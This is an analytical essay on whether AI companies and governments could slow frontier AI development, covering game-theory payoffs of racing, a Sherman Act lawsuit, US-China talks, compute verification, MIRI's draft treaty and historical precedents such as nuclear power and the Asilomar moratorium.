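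Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is the new measure most likely to have an effect soon. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a six-week delay would leave it about 21% lower than without the delay. That difference is much too small to show up in METR's measurements. It could be even smaller, because Anthropic can spend the extra weeks on experiments that improve the eventual model. The company plans to decide in January whether its safety and security work has advanced enough to begin the run.

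## Whether competing companies and states would keep to a limit

A limit on AI development lasts only if the companies and governments it binds would rather keep it than break it. All of them may want everyone to slow down, yet each may fear that a rival will carry on. Whether they keep to the limit despite that fear depends on how much a lead is worth, how dangerous racing is and how soon the others would notice cheating.

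### The incentive to race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to hold back or race. If one gets ahead, it gains w and the other loses w. Racing also risks a catastrophe in which each loses 100. The chance of catastrophe is q1 if one developer races and q2 if both do.

If w is 10, q1 is 5% and q2 is 8%, a developer that races alone expects a payoff of 10 − 5 = 5, and the one left behind expects −10 − 5 = −15. The table gives A's expected payoff first, then B's.

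| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −15, 5 |
| A races | 5, −15 | −8, −8 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. Racing gets A 5 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −8 instead of −15 if B races too. B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with −8, though each would have got 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Mutual restraint is stable if neither side gains by breaking it alone, which requires w to be less than 100 × q1. Belief in self-sustaining acceleration raises both w and q1. It raises w because a lead becomes more valuable over time. Under steady exponential growth, a seven-month lead is always worth the same multiple of capability. Under the equation dx/dt = 0.5·x² per year, a developer seven months ahead starts out 1.4 times as capable as its rival, and is 2.4 times as capable a year later and 36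 times as capable about five months after that. Belief in acceleration also raises q1, because faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix a dangerous fault.

Suppose this belief raises w to 30, q1 to 35% and q2 to 50%.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −65, −5 |
| A races | −5, −65 | −50, −50 |

Each side now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or races. With these numbers, each should hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will. If w were 50 instead of 30, both would race again. A government that expects an intelligence explosion can therefore choose either policy, depending on whether it gives more weight to the prize or the danger. The two sides may also disagree about the danger, and a side that takes it seriously has little reason to trust a rival that doesn't.

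Restraint is easier to sustain when the choice comes up repeatedly. Suppose that in the first table, both sides race permanently once either is caught cheating. The cheater gains 5 a round until the other side notices, and loses 8 a round afterwards. If each round has a 70% chance of leading to another, the cheater loses on average when the other side notices after one round, but gains when it takes three rounds. Acceleration makes cheating more tempting because a lead may become decisive before the other side can respond.

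A breach of the limit could easily go unnoticed for weeks to months. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress write that AI companies seem to use their best models internally for that long before releasing them.

### What the companies have agreed to

Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed his proposals the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

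These endorsements are weak evidence of whether the companies would keep to a limit. In both tables, each developer prefers mutual restraint to a race, so a developer could sincerely call for restraint while intending to cheat. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes those talks as cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow or halt development. Anthropic's postponed training run is better evidence of intent because the company gives something up by waiting.

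### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four providers in a federal court in California. They rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They argue that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable because the products will improve more slowly than under competition. The law, they say, does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

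The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order. According to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), the order would forbid joint limits on computing power, training, release dates and the speed of development. Each company could still slow down on its own. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

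*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as proof of intent.

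That argument has an obvious gap, because US courts don't normally infer an agreement just because competitors say similar things, and a company can endorse pacing without promising its rivals anything. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, since a cautious lawyer will advise a company not to ask for permission if the request can be used as evidence of guilt.

### Which agreements competition law threatens

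US courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, without considering whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. Safety isn't automatically a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers had to ban competitive bidding to protect the public from unsafe work.

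| What companies do | Antitrust risk | Effect on the pace of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company slows down by its own decision | Very low | Slows that company |
| Share information about attacks or dangerous behaviour | Low | None directly |
| Agree on common safety tests | Depends on whether the tests go further than safety requires | Slows a company that fails them |
| Agree on limits to training, speed or release dates | High | Slows all of them |
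| Obey a limit that the government imposes | Very low | Slows all of them |

Competition law poses a serious risk to private agreements on the pace of AI development, but little risk to companies that exchange warnings. Several experts quoted in The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* pointed out that US authorities already allow companies to share cybersecurity information. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can do more joint safety work through existing routes than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

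For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether competitors that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most of those quoted opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A company can already ask either agency for its view of a planned agreement before carrying it out. One respondent warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another objected to weighing safety against lost competition, because antitrust agencies lack the expertise and might then have to weigh other social goals too. One wanted the government to regulate AI directly instead, saying the leading developers had shown that their own incentives would not keep it safe.

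Agency guidance could make it legally less risky for companies to adopt common safety tests. It would do less to protect a joint cap on training, because customers could still sue whatever the agency's opinion.

Politicians have shown little interest in a wider exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because together these could protect them from new competitors. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, far more than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request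 a ruse, though they too want structured safety talks.

A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff has better prospects. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their models. Bloomberg reported that Congress had added it to the annual defence bill. The bill would protect the exchange of warnings, which is already the safer kind of cooperation. Companies would still need a government to impose a binding limit on pace.

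### The American and Chinese responses

President Trump has refused to impose a limit. The day after Amodei's essay, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). He also called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. In the payoff tables' terms, he sees a large prize and little danger, so racing looks better to him whatever China does.

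Amodei said that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but in his essay he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's government said it wanted cooperation but rejected Amodei's version of it. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

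China has a reason to resist a joint slowdown that preserves the United States' lead in chips, because it would be accepting second place as well as slower progress. Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead because he thinks China being ahead in AI would be a grave danger. Chip restrictions could give the United States more time to slow down alone, but they also make China less likely to join in.

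At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China nevertheless set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Trump, describing the meeting, said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead.

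Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also said that the agreement would not affect competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

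UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and that the two sides scheduled its second round for 27 November. They planned to exchange methods for testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. The incident channel could still help the two governments reach a later agreement, because learning about each other's accidents may lead them to agree on how dangerous racing is. In the second table, restraint can become stable when both sides think the danger is high.

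### How long one country could slow down alone

A country that is ahead doesn't need an agreement to slow down for a while. If its lead is L months at the rival's pace, and it slows to a fraction s of that pace, the rival catches up after

T = L / (1 − s)

months. The table applies this to Epoch AI's average American lead of seven months, and to lower and higher estimates of four and nine.

| American pace compared with China's | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead | Nine-month lead |
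| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete stop | 4 months | 7 | 9 |
| One-half | 8 months | 14 | 18 |
| Three-quarters | 16 months | 28 | 36 |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't increase the total delay. If the United States has a seven-month lead and halves its pace, a rival that keeps its own pace catches up after 14 months. By then the United States has made seven months' progress, so it is seven months behind where it would have been. If it stops instead, the rival catches up after seven months, and the delay is the same. Slowing alone can therefore delay the most advanced AI by about as much as the lead, and by less if the country wants to stay ahead.

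Chinese companies' pace may change too. They learn partly by copying American models, so they might slow down when the Americans do. If half of their progress depended on the Americans' pace, they would fall to three-quarters of their old speed when the Americans fell to half. The seven-month lead would then last 28 months instead of 14, and the total delay would be 14 months. But if Chinese companies doubled their pace, as METR thinks Anthropic did, they would close the lead in three and a half months if the Americans stopped completely.

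A single company has less room to delay because its lead over its closest rivals is usually shorter. Anthropic's six-week postponement would use up half of a three-month lead if its rivals kept working and Anthropic made no other progress in that time.

### What inspectors could check

For a longer delay, rivals would have to slow down together, and each would want proof that the others were doing so. Large data centres are the easiest to check. An H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need around 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Inspectors could also count new chips at the factories, since so few companies make the most advanced ones.

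Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled into China is uncertain by more than a factor of five. Its median is 660,000 H100s, and a country that hid 1% of that would have 6,600. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips could perform 10^24 operations in about two days and 10^26 in a little over seven months. An agreement that starts by counting existing chips would therefore need a much more accurate count than anyone has now.

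Outsiders also cannot easily tell what a data centre is doing, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of automated researchers. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would need computing records, devices that monitor the chips, or limits on how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Companies and armies would object that such access could expose their secrets. Anthropic cut much of the evidence from METR's report although it had invited METR in, and a rival government seeking to inspect a data centre could expect less help.

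Algorithmic ideas are the hardest to observe. A researcher can work one out on paper, test it on a few chips and carry it in their head to another laboratory. If the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to sustain itself, hidden research on chips already installed could undo the agreement.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed an agreement meant to cover both chips and research. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that would halt dangerous AI advances but keep existing, safe uses of AI.

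The draft caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a registered facility that inspectors can monitor. The limit on unregistered chips is low so that evading the cap is slow. Sixteen H100s at 40% of their top speed would take about two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But a group that small draws only about 22 kilowatts, which many office buildings could supply without attracting attention. A cheater could also try to link several such groups.

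The draft also bans research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on more efficient training. Without this ban, better algorithms would gradually undo the cap on training compute. Countries would look for forbidden research through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. They could respond to serious violations even by sabotaging or destroying another country's AI hardware.

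Scher and colleagues believe the plan would prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but they accept that new training methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist. Recent events support their point about political will. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Some American politicians disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

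The agreement would also be hard to enforce. A threat to destroy data centres might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start a war worse than the violation. The United States and China could therefore hold each other to the agreement mainly by threatening to resume racing to develop AI. That threat works only if they detect cheating early, and prohibited research is the hardest kind of cheating to detect early.

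The research ban would also restrict liberty the most. Researchers could break the law by publishing a more efficient training method, even if they had built nothing dangerous, and in the United States the ban would face a First Amendment challenge. The legal status of many useful methods would be unclear, because a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. Governments would need to monitor people as well as machines, and officials with the power to forbid ideas might misuse it.

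How much the halt would reduce growth would depend on how long it lasted. People could go on finding uses for existing models, which might raise productivity for years, but they would lose whatever better models could have contributed. Fist and Khan suggest this might include new cures and abundant robotic labour. Investors would also lose much of the money they have put into data centres for training larger models. Governments that think AI is likely to destroy humanity would accept these losses readily, but the agreement also needs the signatures of governments that put the danger at a fraction of a percent, and they would not.

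## What regulation did to earlier technologies

Governments and scientists have slowed powerful technologies before, in one case for decades. Four cases have figures good enough to compare: nuclear power in the United States, gene splicing in the 1970s, nuclear weapons tests, and genetically modified crops in Europe. Comparing them requires knowing how fast each technology was advancing, what the rule restricted, what happened to the pace, and what else could explain any change.

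### Nuclear power in the United States

In the early 1970s, American electricity demand was growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double every ten years. The Nixon administration wanted 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000.

Regulators demanded safer nuclear plants and kept changing the requirements during construction, but they never capped the number of plants. Pielke (2026) reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the number of official guides on design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it. The rules became stricter still after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979.

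Builders needed 40 to 60 months for a nuclear plant that they completed in the 1960s, but routinely 150 to 200 months for one of the same type by the late 1970s. The overnight cost, which excludes interest, rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt to nearly $11,000. By 1983, utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*. Even so, nuclear output more than doubled between the Three Mile Island accident and 1990, because plants approved earlier were still starting up.

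Researchers disagree about how much regulation raised the cost of building nuclear reactors. Pielke cites *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which found that reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build. Overnight cost excludes interest, so he attributes the increase to redesign and rework.

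But costs had already risen by 190% among the 48 reactors that builders started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident, according to the Cato Institute. The accident therefore can't be the only cause. Regulation could still have contributed, because the number of regulatory guides grew almost sevenfold in the same decade.

Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, put more weight on economics. After the oil shock of 1973, growth in electricity demand fell to around 3% a year. By 1975 utilities had 35% spare capacity, compared with their normal target of 15% to 20%. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which hurt projects that took ten years to earn anything. Some reactor builders had started work with only a tenth of the design complete. About 40% of the reactor cancellations came before the accident, and utilities eventually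 cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The industry would therefore have shrunk anyway, though perhaps by less.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Some of that increase came from complying with safety rules, but the 72% is not an estimate of regulation's share.

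They also studied in detail the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site accounted for about 30% of the rise in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017. Redesign accounted for roughly another 30%, and most of the rest came from declining performance by construction crews. Safety was one motive for the redesign, so regulation's full share could be above 30%. But the building's direct cost was only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant, and regulation's share may be different for the rest of the plant.

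Comparisons between countries don't settle the matter either. South Korea built one standard design repeatedly, and its overnight costs fell by about half between 1972 and 1997. Pielke concludes that the American increase was a policy choice. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the Korean figures come from the country's own nuclear utility and that nobody independent has audited them. They accept that regulation after the accident raised American costs, but warn against overstating its effect. The Breakthrough Institute's summary of the cost study mentions a plant that counts against blaming regulation alone, St. Lucie-2 in Florida, which its owners finished in six years at $3,100 per kilowatt.

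*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) gives the largest estimate. They compared the United States with a weighted mix of other countries and concluded that it would have about 200 more reactors today if the Three Mile Island accident hadn't happened. This comparison attributes to the accident everything that set the United States apart after 1979, including its glut of power stations, so 200 is probably too high. They also found from patents that research on nuclear energy fell behind, which they attribute to the lack of a future market for it.

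Regulation probably caused a substantial part of the slowdown, though nobody can say how much, by making every plant slower and more expensive to build. By contrast, the American AI laws now in force mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, which adds very little to the cost of a training run.

### The pause on gene splicing

Advances in recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, were coming months apart. Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial DNA in 1972. By the summer of 1973 other researchers were inserting foreign genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some scientists feared that these experiments might create bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics.

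In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that many objected but everyone complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, recommended in February 1975 that the work resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976.

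The rules matched the precautions to the danger. The riskiest permitted experiments needed airlocks and protective clothing. Others had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory. No American law required these precautions, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold the money.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* concludes that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly. The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence of safety built up, and by 1995 most such experiments were unregulated. Medicines and other products took longer than scientists had predicted, but Berg and Singer blame the difficulty of the science. They had helped organise the conference, so they had some reason to play down its drawbacks.

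Hardly anyone was yet making money from the technology, which helped. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, partly because economic self-interest now plays a larger role in them. Katja Grace's case study for MIRI, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), noted that eminent biologists had led the effort, whereas AI researchers rarely led action on the risks of AI. This is no longer true of AI researchers, since the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI both signed the staff letter of July 2026. Berg's point about money still applies, because the signatories work for companies with products to sell.

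### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Nuclear weapons were improving quickly when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. The nuclear powers had carried out about 178 tests in 1962. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

The three governments obeyed the treaty and went on testing underground. The United States held 96 tests in 1962 and about 45 in 1964, but the treaty doesn't explain most of that drop. The 1962 number was unusually high because a three-year pause in testing had ended the year before and both sides were catching up. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground.

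Weapons development also continued. By 1970 the United States was deploying missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at separate targets. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public. It was also easy to check, because an explosion in the atmosphere scatters debris that other countries can detect. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. France and China never signed, and France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

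The signatories of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty gave up little, since it still allowed underground tests, which the Americans had been conducting since 1957. A ban on releasing powerful AI models could similarly protect the public from some misuse while companies kept using the models internally for research.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Farmers planted about 1.7 million hectares of genetically modified (GM) crops worldwide in 1996 and about 28 million in 1998. In October 1998 the European Union stopped approving new GM crops because several governments blocked applications until the EU had better rules on labelling and tracing. No law imposed the halt, which ended in May 2004 when the EU approved a type of sweetcorn for food.

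By 2004 the world total had almost tripled, to about 81 million hectares. Spain was the only EU country that grew much, with about 58,000 hectares of maize from varieties approved before the halt. Research in Europe also declined, with field trials falling by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001.

European shoppers were also rejecting genetically modified foods, and supermarkets had begun to remove them, so farmers might have planted few modified crops even without the halt. Planting in the EU stayed below 200,000 hectares long after the halt ended, which supports this, but some governments kept national bans, so the effect of demand is hard to isolate. European farmers continued to import modified soya to feed their animals.

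The halt kept the technology out of European fields but didn't stop its development elsewhere. A region that imposed a similar halt on AI would fall behind far sooner. The world's planted area took six years to almost triple, while AI's time horizon almost triples in about six months if it doubles every four months.

### The argument from precedent

These four cases are a small sample. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, many of which still needed proper study.

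Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes weapons that states considered or began developing but then abandoned. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they didn't.

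Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, makes a similar case for technologies with obvious economic value, including nuclear energy, human cloning and some medical research. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. She also points out that very different countries have often ended up equally cautious without signing any agreement, which weakens the common objection that restraint always requires a treaty.

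Both lists show that people don't always build a technology just because they can. We can't use them to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because Maas and Grace looked for cases of restraint and didn't count failed attempts. Some of the examples may not be restraint. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars a century ago partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. Grace herself wonders whether chemical and biological weapons "just aren't useful". The strep vaccine is a real case of restraint, and it shows that restraint can lead to deaths.

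Maas thinks a technology was easier to abandon if it needed many years of work before it earned anything, belonged to one institution, or was unpopular with the public. He finds these features weak or absent in AI.

### When restraint lasted

Four conditions seem to have mattered most: equipment that outsiders can see, few producers, weak commercial demand and shared fear.

| Case | Visible equipment | Few producers | Weak demand | Shared fear |
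| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US nuclear power | Yes | Few reactor makers, many utilities | Yes, from the mid-1970s | Widespread after 1979 |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Small field with one main funder | Yes, few products yet | Among leading biologists, until evidence reassured them |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Yes | Yes | Yes, underground tests would do | Yes, of fallout |
| Modified crops in the EU | Partly | Few seed companies, many farmers | In Europe only | In Europe only |
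| AI in 2026 | Data centres yes, algorithms no | At the frontier only | No | Partly |

Gene splicing is the only one of the four earlier cases in which a violation would have been easy to hide. Biologists still obeyed the moratorium, but it lasted only seven months, and they expected to be allowed to resume their research. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases in which private actors restrained themselves in a situation somewhat like AI's. Such efforts seemed more likely when the field was small, the danger was obvious and the government looked ready to intervene.

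Restraint lasted longest when the people giving something up didn't badly want it. American utilities had too many power stations, the nuclear powers could test underground, and European shoppers didn't want modified food. Four cases can't prove that demand matters more than the other conditions, but the pattern is a bad sign for restraining AI, since the fast-growing revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic shows strong demand.

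The other conditions partly hold. The first two are weaker because of hidden research and because followers need fewer chips, and President Trump doesn't share many AI researchers' fear.

### Technologies that did not improve themselves

None of these earlier technologies did a large share of the research on its successor. A nuclear reactor, for example, couldn't design a better one. Recombinant DNA came closest, because biologists used it to develop further techniques, but people still chose and ran the experiments. By contrast, Claude already leads about a quarter of the research work at Anthropic.

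When American utilities stopped ordering reactors, reactor research lost its funding and its purpose. An AI company that is barred from releasing its next model or buying more chips can still run as many AI researchers as its existing chips allow. If the feedback from AI to AI research became strong enough, those researchers could keep speeding up progress under a rule that would have stopped progress in an earlier technology.

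The same feedback could also make a well-aimed rule more powerful than any earlier one. A long waiting period before internal use, like the one Amodei proposed, would keep a company from using its most capable model for research, whereas a ban on reactors didn't make nuclear engineers any less capable.
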